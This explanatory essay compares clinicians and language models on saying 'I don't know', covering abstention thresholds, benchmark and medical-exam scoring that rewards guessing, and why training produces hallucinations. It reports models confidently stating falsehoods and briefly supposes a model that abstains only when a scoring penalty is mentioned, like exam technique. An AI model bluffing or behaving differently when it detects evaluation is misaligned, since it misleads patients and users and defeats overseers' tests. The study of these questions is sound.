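# Why language models and clinicians answer when they do not know

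## What counts as not knowing, and when it is right to hold back

Clinicians and language models often give an answer when "I don't know" would be more accurate. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Doctors use them to look up treatments and check diagnoses, and patients ask them questions directly. When a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact, machine-learning researchers call it a hallucination. Medicine has an older literature on the same problem in clinicians, mostly under the terms "overconfidence" and "tolerance of uncertainty".

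In May 2026, Andrea Sikora, Leo Celi and Raja-Elie Abdulnour compared clinicians and language models in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, a short opinion article in the New England Journal of Medicine. In their example, someone asks a resident, a doctor training in a specialty, about a patient's rising creatinine. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level can mean the kidneys are failing. The resident says "I don't know," but a model given the same question answers fluently.

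The resident's reply is useful because it gives the care team a chance to get the answer right. CancerConnect's *When AI Can't Say "I Don't Know"*, a summary of the article for patients, describes the team slowing down, reviewing the medicines and consulting a specialist. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, describe how doctors "borrow comfort" from colleagues at such moments, talking a case through to check their own reasoning. They warn that a model's confident wording can make a doctor feel that the question is settled when the uncertainty is as large as before. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues tested models on a problem close to the kidney example in *User Beware*. They asked freely available models for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous dialysis. The recommendations varied widely and often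 disagreed with the published evidence, but the models presented them confidently.

The comparison slightly favors the resident, because it sets what a good trainee should say against what a model typically does. How often real trainees say this is an empirical question. Interventions can also make models better at admitting uncertainty, which they do not do by default, according to DeBonis's *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, an article from Sikora's university.

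### Three kinds of ignorance

The resident's "I don't know" could mean several things. Perhaps one of the patient's drugs damages kidneys and the resident never learned this, though the ward pharmacist knows it. Perhaps the resident knows the relevant medicine, but nobody has recorded the patient's urine output since morning. Or perhaps the family has asked whether the kidneys will fully recover, and no one can say.

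The answerer may lack the knowledge, information about the case may be missing, or nobody may know the answer. The same three distinctions apply to factual questions. A language model may have no record of who won a minor engineering prize. It cannot identify the winner of "the match last night" until the user specifies which match. Nobody knows how many people will be alive in 2100.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Looking something up or asking a colleague fills a gap in the answerer's knowledge, but it doesn't supply a missing urine measurement. *CURE-AI*, a proposed design for medical AI, gives an example of missing case information. When told of a patient with high blood sugar, a standard model recommends starting long-acting insulin. The alternative system replies that high blood sugar is probable, but that it has paused its treatment advice because twelve hours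 of glucose readings are missing, and it asks the clinician to supply them.

Tests of language models tend not to separate these cases. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which measures whether models decline questions they should decline, has its automated grader put answers that are "unknown" and answers outside the model's own knowledge in one category. This does no harm to the scoring, but the difference matters to patients. A patient who hears "I don't know" when the truth is "nobody knows" may spend months looking for a doctor who knows. Sikora and her co-authors add that patients' goals and values differ. Whether a frail patient should start dialysis depends partly on what that patient wants from the time left, so a clinician who has not asked is missing information about the case, however good the evidence on dialysis is.

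### Abstaining, hedging and deferring

Abstention is declining to give a substantive answer. The resident abstains about the creatinine. A model abstains when it replies that it does not know who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

A hedge is an answer with words that mark it as uncertain, such as "probably dehydration, though I'm not sure" or "I think it was Sugeno, but I may be wrong."

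Deferral means passing the question to someone better placed to answer it, as when the resident phones a kidney specialist or the chatbot sends the user to the IEEE's awards office. Systems often abstain so that they can defer. *Second Opinion Needed*, an article on medical AI, argues that a diagnostic system should abstain when uncertainty about a patient is large so that clinicians can bring in more expertise or collect more data. Monnerat, in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?*, complains that models answer fluently when they should "pause, ask, or escalate". These are separate skills, since a system could be good at stopping but very bad at working out whom to call.

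Some researchers define "abstention" much more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, includes expressions of uncertainty, conflicting conclusions and refusals on grounds of harm, and classes replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as "partial abstention". *AbstentionBench* also counts a sufficiently strong caveat. Models appear to hold back more under the broad definition than the narrow one because it includes hedged answers, which still make claims that can be false. Refusals on grounds of harm are different because the model may know the answer, as when it refuses to explain how to make a poison.

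Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a radiologist calls a hundred scans "80% likely to be cancer" and about eighty of them are, the radiologist is well calibrated at that level. So is a model that gives a hundred trivia answers at 70% confidence and gets about seventy right. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, and it doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers. Deciding when to abstain also requires discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

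### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering pays only if p is greater than (1 − p) × L. Gathering the terms in p gives p × (1 + L) > L, and therefore

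p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. Here is how it moves for someone who is 60% sure:

| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The person knows the same amount in every row, but they should answer at L = 1 and abstain at L = 3. The top row is accuracy-only scoring, where a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so any guess is worth making.

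*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of models state a threshold openly, and suggests 50%, 75% and 90% as natural choices. (Its first version pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but the rule gives 3; a penalty of 2 yields a threshold of 67%.) The paper acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That seems right, and it limits the rule. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has chosen the penalty, L, but a wrong answer about a prize-winner and a wrong insulin dose need very different values of L, and a chatbot may get both questions within a minute.

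The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked on machines that read printed characters, and wanted them to be able to set a doubtful character aside for a rescan or a human inspector. Engineers call this the reject option, and in the terms above it is a deferral. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based version to Chow's 1970 paper, though Chow there traces the optimal rule itself to a paper of 1957. In Chow (1970), *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, the machine rejects whenever the probability of its best guess falls below 1 − t, where

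t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

If the loss is −1 for a correct answer (a gain of one point), 0 for rejecting and L for an error, then t = 1/(1 + L), and 1 − t is the L/(1 + L) derived above.

Chow also showed that preventing one error usually takes more than one rejection, because a rejected item might have come out right. In one of the paper's worked examples, two kinds of pattern overlap, and a machine that always answers gets one item in eight wrong. Rejecting everything in the region of overlap eliminates those errors, but that region holds three items in eight, and the machine would have read two of every three correctly. The first rejections fall on the most doubtful items, while later ones discard more and more correct answers for each error they prevent.

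This assumes that the answerer knows p. Suppose someone feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time on such questions. At L = 3, they think they clear the 75% threshold and expect to gain 0.2 points per answer, but they lose 0.6 on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point for machines that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong. This is a serious worry in medicine. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review from September 2026, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and that models in those studies were often overconfident when wrong. In March 2026, MIT News described a design from Celi's group in which a model must first rate its own certainty about a diagnosis, which helps to the extent that the rating is calibrated.

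### What changes in a clinic

Skipping an exam question can carry no penalty, but a patient stays ill while the doctor holds back. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining loses c points, answering is better when the probability of being right, p, satisfies p > (L − c) / (1 + L). This threshold is lower than when abstaining has no penalty. With L = 3, someone who is 60% sure should abstain if there is no penalty for abstaining, but should answer if the penalty is more than 0.6 points.

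Doctors can do more than answer or keep quiet, and they often have to choose a treatment before they have a diagnosis. In the standard analysis, by the American physicians Pauker and Kassirer, B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H is the harm of treating one who does not, and p is the probability that the patient has it. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, that is, when p > H / (B + H). This is the exam rule with L equal to H/B. As an invented example, suppose a doctor suspects bacterial meningitis, and antibiotics do nine times as much good to a patient who has it as harm to one who does not. The treatment threshold is then 10%. Nine in ten patients at that threshold do not have meningitis, but above it treating everyone is the better policy.

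Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of a test, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth its risks only between the two, where the doctor acts on the result.

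To see where the two lines fall, let a test detect a share s of the sick, wrongly flag a share f of the healthy, and carry a cost r of its own. Testing beats doing nothing when

p > (f × H + r) / (s × B + f × H),

and it beats treating straight away when

p < ((1 − f) × H − r) / ((1 − f) × H + (1 − s) × B).

Suppose B = 9 and H = 1 as before, and the test has 90% sensitivity, a 10% false-alarm rate and a small harm, r, of 0.05. The doctor should then leave the patient untreated if the probability of disease is below about 2%, test if it is between 2% and 47%, and treat without testing if it is above 47%. But r has to include the harm of waiting for the result as well as the risk of the procedure, and in a fast-moving infection the harm of waiting is large. As r grows, the range in which the doctor should test narrows. At r = 0.72 it shrinks to a single point at 10%, which was the treatment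 threshold when there was no test. If r is any larger, the doctor should decide whether to treat without testing first.

Acting under uncertainty is therefore different from claiming to know. A doctor who gives antibiotics at a 15% probability of meningitis may be acting well, but telling the family that the patient has meningitis would be wrong in 17 out of 20 such cases. The doctor can consistently say "I don't know what this is, and I'm starting antibiotics now," so the prescription should not be taken as a sign of overconfidence.

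The point also favours answering. Someone who has to make a decision tonight may get more from a chatbot's hedged answer than from an abstention, provided the hedge reflects how likely the answer is to be right. A chatbot that declines questions it would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention, leaves that person with less information.

### In what sense a model "prefers" to answer

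When we say that a model "prefers" guessing to admitting ignorance, we are describing a pattern in its behaviour and the training that produced that pattern. We do not mean that the model dreads looking foolish, as a resident who guesses may.

Researchers can measure how abstention varies with a model's confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence in their choices. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a prompt advising the model to pick it if no answer was clearly correct. For each model, they fitted a curve relating confidence in the first round to abstention in the second, and used it to find the confidence at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For Gemma 3 27B,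 a Google model, this was 38.6%.

By the threshold rule, 38.6% is the right confidence cutoff for abstaining if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points. Gemma therefore behaved as though a wrong answer lost fewer points than a right one earned, even though the prompt urged caution. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained so rarely (4% of the time) that Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a different prompt would probably change the figure. Still, a figure like this lets us define "prefers to answer" precisely, as answering at confidence levels where abstaining would score better under a stated penalty.

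Training adjusts a model's internal settings to make outputs that scored well more likely. If guessing scored better than abstaining during training, the finished model will tend to guess, even if it has no wish to please or fear of embarrassment.

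## How exams and benchmarks reward guessing

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and medical licensing exams often do the same. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring is part of the reason models still guess after years of work on the problem. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is the Nature version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

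### The argument from scoring

Under accuracy-only scoring, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher if it is right. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the test-taker believes, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. If the question has a right answer, at least one candidate must have some chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

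*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about ten points, while a model that always answers "I don't know" scores none. The guessing model also makes about 3,640 false statements, which do not affect its score.

Many important benchmarks work this way. Of ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues took from four popular leaderboards in June 2025, only WildBench gives any real credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users' chats on a ten-point scale. The grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" can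 therefore score below a partly invented answer. On SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, a model that reports it cannot find the fix scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues picked them for their influence. One of them, the HELM leaderboard, shows a small selection from a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which credit abstention. For example, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration alongside accuracy, but accuracy is the headline figure.

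Developers use benchmark scores to choose among training data, model designs and training methods, and they publish the scores when they launch a model. A method that makes a model abstain when unsure will usually lower its accuracy score, because the model loses the points it would have gained from lucky guesses. Developers are therefore less likely to keep the method, even if nobody at the company wants a model that bluffs.

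### Two models on the same questions

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. One is about the years when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They asked each question as it stands, then again with a note that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

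| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is nearly five points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If a point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5, while a model that answered nothing would score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gave earlier figures, in which o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, and GPT-5-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. In that run, o4-mini was again more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

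The last row of the table allows a rough check on whether GPT-5-mini abstained on the right questions. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, the ones it had been withholding were right only about 9% of the time. By the threshold rule, withholding them was the better choice if the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of a point. Almost any user would set a higher penalty, yet the abstentions were enough to put GPT-5-mini behind on accuracy.

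### Stating the rules in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. The same question can also be asked with a penalty of 0, 3 or 9 points.

In February 2026 they tested how such rules would change the results of a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. The method relies on the fact that a model's answers tend to vary more when it makes them up than when it knows the answer. They tested it on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5,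 xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
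| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for all four models, including a ten-point drop for Gemini. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of questions answered wrongly. For Gemini, that share fell from 28% to 9%, so the check removed nearly two wrong answers for every right one. Anyone who minds an error at least half as much as they value a right answer should prefer the results with the check, but accuracy reflects only the ten-point drop.

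In the middle column, models already score higher with the check, even though nobody had told them about the penalty. So the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive for developers. Stating the rule also lets the model adapt to it. Without any check, GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question states the penalty, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. A cautious model can also guess more when it knows the rule, and Claude's accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question says that wrong guesses carry no penalty.

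The check gave small gains even at a stated penalty of zero, for instance from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini. These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the method could not lose points by leaving questions unanswered.

At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so it would have done better to decline every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. They overestimated their chances of being right, and stating the scoring rule doesn't correct that. The check is only a partial remedy. It takes three calls to the model for each question and doesn't catch a mistake the model makes twice.

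Kalai and colleagues did not train any models in this experiment. It shows which method would win under each scoring rule, but not whether developers would adopt the winner or whether their models would guess less in ordinary use.

### Guessing penalties in medical exams

Medical examiners have argued over the same choice for decades. Number-right scoring counts the correct answers and ignores the rest, so it is accuracy-only scoring under another name. Formula scoring subtracts something for each wrong answer. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study from a Portuguese medical school, gives the usual version:

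score = C − W / D,

where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones, and D the number of incorrect options per question. On a four-option question D is 3, so each error costs a third of a point.

Take an exam of 100 four-option questions and a student who knows 60 of the answers. If she guesses the other 40 blindly, she will get about 10 right and 30 wrong. If she can rule out two options on each of them, she will get about 20 right and 20 wrong. Her expected scores are:

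| Scoring | Leaves 40 blank | Guesses 40 blindly | Guesses 40 between two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-right | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Formula scoring, −1/3 per error | 60 | 60 | 73.3 |
| −1 per error | 60 | 40 | 60 |

Formula scoring cancels the expected gain from blind guessing. An error penalty of 1/3 puts the correctness threshold at 25%, which is the chance of a blind guess being right on four options. Any better guess still raises the expected score, so a student who can rule out even one option should answer. Formula scoring therefore requires far less caution than a clinic would, although people often describe it as a way to discourage guessing. Only the third rule lowers the expected score whenever someone answers with less than a 50% chance of being right.

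Licensing exams in the United States and Britain do not go even that far. American doctors have to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The USMLE (2026) bulletin says candidates typically need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to pass, and it mentions no deduction for wrong answers. If the exam above had that pass mark, a student who knows 50 answers would fail if she left the rest blank. If she guessed, she would score 62 or 63 on average, which is enough to pass.

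The Medical Schools Council's *UK Medical School Applied Knowledge Test Student Handbook* describes British graduates' licensing test as 200 five-option questions without negative marking. The rule is still in place for 2026, according to the St Emlyn's *MLA Revision Guide*. Bradford VTS, a British training site for general practitioners, tells trainees never to leave a question blank in an exam without negative marking.

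Progress tests have been the main exception. Students in every year of medical school sit the same kind of exam several times a year, and it is set at the level of a new graduate, so first-year students cannot be expected to know most of the answers. The Dutch version had 200 questions, and about 10,000 students took each sitting, according to *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*. Every question had a "don't know" option, shown as a question mark and worth zero. Students lost between a quarter of a point and a full point for each wrong answer, depending on the number of options. Progress tests in Britain, Germany and Canada have also used formula scoring.

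The Dutch included the question mark for an educational reason as well as a statistical one. *The progress test of medicine*, an account of the Dutch experience, says students should learn that they cannot know everything. The Portuguese study similarly says that number-right exams, where students answer nearly every question, give them no practice in recognizing what they don't know, a habit they will need as doctors.

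### Why examiners dropped the penalty

Students differ in how willing they are to guess, and formula scores reflect this as well as their knowledge. In *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, Muijtjens, Mameren and colleagues (1999) measured the effect among medical students at Maastricht University. The students took two true-false tests with a "don't know" option, then replaced every "don't know" with a guess. The guesses did slightly better than chance, by 4.5% on one test and 5.9% on the other, so students who used the option freely had given up points. Forcing an answer raised the average score, counted as right minus wrong, by 2.5% and 3.4%. These gains were modest compared with the 11% standard deviation of students' scores.

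The "don't know" option also had the benefit of making the tests more reliable, meaning that they ranked students more consistently. Forced guesses make rankings less consistent by adding luck to everyone's score. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.72 and 0.74 on the two tests with the option, and 0.66 on both without it. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, report that two later groups of experts both cited the Maastricht study, but one recommended formula scoring for progress tests and the other advised against it.

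Ravesloot and colleagues ran a larger trial with 337 Dutch radiology residents. Each resident took one half of a true-false test with a "don't know" option and a penalty, and the other half with neither. The residents chose "don't know" on 26% to 30% of the items where it was available. Their scores on the half without the option, used as the measure of knowledge, explained 27% of the variation in the penalized scores beyond training length and other background factors. Their use of "don't know" explained a further 8%. Reliability was again higher with the option, at 0.74 against 0.62.

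The 8% is probably an overestimate of how much caution distorts the scores. The forced half was a noisy measure of knowledge, with a reliability of 0.62. Residents who know less also choose "don't know" more often, so some of the 8% may be differences in knowledge that the forced half missed.

The bias may also affect men and women differently. *A study of gender-specific differences in online platform in medical education* reports Baldiga's (2014) finding that women leave more questions unanswered than men with comparable knowledge when errors are penalized. *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* (2009) found a similar pattern among medical students: women abstained 3% more and had 3% fewer right answers, with no significant difference in wrong ones. The researchers chose the 15 exams in that study because they showed large gender differences, so the typical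 gap is likely to be smaller.

A penalty for wrong answers can disadvantage women, but the effect seems to depend on the type of question and the group. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (2013) found no significant difference between men and women on single-answer questions with a penalty. Among the radiology residents, choosing "don't know" lowered women's scores less than men's.

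The Dutch medical schools dropped the question-mark option after May 2022, when they moved to a computer-adaptive test. The computer picks each question based on the student's earlier answers, so first-year students now get fewer questions they have no chance of answering and have less need for an option to decline. The schools made the change partly because the old test was biased against cautious students and partly because they wanted a more efficient and reliable test.

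In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) followed 5,914 students through the switch. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had used the question mark more generally did better on the new one. They had evidently known more than their old scores showed. The effect was strongest in the first year and about half as large by the fifth. Within clusters of fifth-year students with similar results, the pattern mostly reversed, and students who had used the question mark more did worse on the new test. The researchers suggest that some older students had learned to use it tactically, though they had no data on the students' reasons.

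Examiners have also tried to credit partial knowledge directly. In certainty-based marking, students say how sure they are of each answer and lose more marks for a confident error than for a tentative one. This can separate ignorance from overconfidence, which formula scoring can't do, but van Wijk and colleagues note that cautious students tend to understate how sure they are. Elimination testing lets students strike out the options they know to be wrong. In *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (2018), students left fewer blanks under this method than under negative marking, and the gap between men and women narrowed in an exam where they had differed in how many they left.

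### Whether the objection applies to models

A licensing exam has to be fair to the people who take it. If two students know the same amount and the bolder one gets a higher mark, the other has a legitimate complaint. This concern doesn't apply when a cautious model scores below a bold one. Before using a model, a hospital would also want to know how it behaves when it is unsure. A test that measures this behavior along with knowledge is more useful to the hospital, though an examiner who wants to measure only knowledge would call it biased.

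The main statistical argument for penalizing wrong answers in student exams is that the penalty makes scores more reliable. This argument is also weaker for benchmarks as large as SimpleQA, where luck largely averages out over 4,326 questions.

Part of the examiners' objection to formula scoring also applies to language models. A single penalized score mixes knowledge with caution, so someone comparing two models can't tell whether knowledge or caution explains the difference in their scores. But accuracy-only scoring, the most common way of ranking models today, has the same fault if the model isn't told that blanks earn nothing. Students answer nearly everything on a number-right exam because they know this rule. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered because nobody had told it the rule, and its accuracy was 16.0%, below the 21.8% it reached when told to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 lost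 nine points in the same way.

This problem is easy to solve for models. Developers can publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, or run the same questions under several stated penalties. An examiner can't make students resit the same paper under each penalty, and has to give each one a single pass or fail.

The older Dutch students point to a different risk. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing when it doesn't. This would be like exam technique, and testing with an open rubric alone would not reveal it.

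### How much the scoring explains

Benchmarks influence models indirectly, through developers who see the scores and decide what to keep. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues infer this influence from how widely companies publish accuracy figures. They do not compare developers who selected models by accuracy with developers who selected by something else. Training rewards that scored answers the same way would affect a model much more directly. Kalai and colleagues also trace the first errors to next-word training, which comes before any of this selection.

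Accuracy scores also do not seem to alone determine what companies release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it abstained on more than half of the questions in SimpleQA and scored lower on accuracy there than its predecessor. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. The pressure from leaderboards seems real, but companies seem able to resist it, at least if they have decided to care about errors.

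The argument also explains a lack of abstention better than a lack of hedging. Suppose a model writes "I think it was Sugeno, but I may be wrong", and Sugeno is right. A grader that looks only for the right name will give full credit, so the hedge doesn't lower the score. Accuracy-only scoring gives developers a reason to stop a model from saying "I don't know", but not, in such cases, to make it sound sure, so something else has to explain the confident tone. Kalai and colleagues accept that their division of answers into right, wrong and abstained is deliberately simple, and that benchmarks should find a way to handle phrases like "I would guess".

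The parallel is looser for clinicians. Number-right exams train students to answer everything, but students know when they are being examined and can behave differently on a ward, whereas Kalai and colleagues say that current models are always in exam mode. It is also unclear whether exams with a "don't know" option produce doctors who are better at recognizing their limits. Van Wijk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students became less accurate at judging their own knowledge as they went through medical school. They think that senior students are more likely to have improved their exam tactics than their self-knowledge.

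Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an open rubric is less like real use than ordinary scoring with no stated rule, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be for them. The model then has to judge the stakes for itself. A benchmark could test that skill by hiding its penalties and matching them to the likely harm, but its designers would again face the problem of choosing a penalty for each question.

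In November 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, with no mention of stakes. Each gave a different expansion, and all three were wrong. Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always prevent guessing, so the wording of the question cannot be the whole problem. The first version of the paper describes giving an open-source model that instruction and asking for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

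## Why a model answers even when it carries signs of not knowing

Language models start making things up in the first stage of training, before any benchmark has influenced them, and they would do so even if every sentence they learned from were true. Researchers have found signals inside models that help to separate questions with an available answer from questions without one, but models often answer both kinds.

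### How true text leads to false statements

The first stage is next-word training. The model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%.

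Suppose a text reads "Mia Holdner was born on" and the model's training data never mentioned her. A date will follow, but nothing in the training data indicates which one. The model gets the lowest average penalty by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Putting most of it on "I don't know" would raise the penalty, because sentences that begin this way almost never continue like that. When the model later generates text, it picks one of the dates and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

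A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting sentences from its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that either model would be bad at predicting new text, and this stage of training rewards predicting it well.

### A lower limit on errors

The paper turns this into a theorem by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are false ones, drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem says that

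generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's output departs from real text. The last two terms are often small. A model then produces falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements in the test.

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the false statements and rejects 30% of the true ones. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will produce these statements at least 10% of the time. The rejected true statements mean that the model gives a low probability to 30% of real text. If its own output resembles real text in this respect, 30% of that output also consists of low-probability statements, and nearly all of those are false because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. The model therefore produces falsehoods about 40% of the time,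 which is twice the judge's misclassification rate of 20% (the average of 10% and 30%).

δ measures how far the model's output departs from real text. It is the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff. Next-word training tends to close this gap. If the two shares differ, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce the penalty, and training usually makes improvements that simple.

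*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses "calibration" to mean a small δ, which is different from the calibration of stated confidence. A chatbot that declines to guess birthdays can still state its confidence accurately, even though it no longer writes the way its training text does.

### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, how often we should expect a model to be unable to tell true statements from false ones depends on how many of those facts appear exactly once in the training text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed.

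Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays have not yet appeared. A model whose output resembles the text will also state birthdays for new people roughly 20% of the time, and it has to guess the dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model that has only been trained to predict the next word should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

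The number of facts the model has seen only once helps estimate how many it has never seen. The once-seen facts are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorized them.

The full result has some correction terms. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

generative error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% with a million examples, but it rises to about 19% with a billion. The bound can't be much improved, because the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s.

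Models are unlikely to get capital cities wrong because the training text repeats them so often. Capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, since no rule would let anyone work out that Australia's capital is Canberra. But there are only about 200 national capitals and each appears many thousands of times, so s is close to zero. Einstein's birthday is also repeated often enough that models are likely to get it right. In medicine, a model would probably do better on the usual dose of a common painkiller than on the dose of a rarely used drug for a patient on dialysis.

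The result does not cover facts that follow from rules, which *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls systematic facts. A model that has learned to add can get a sum right without having seen it before. Models can also make errors that have nothing to do with how rare a fact is. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

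### What the theorem assumes

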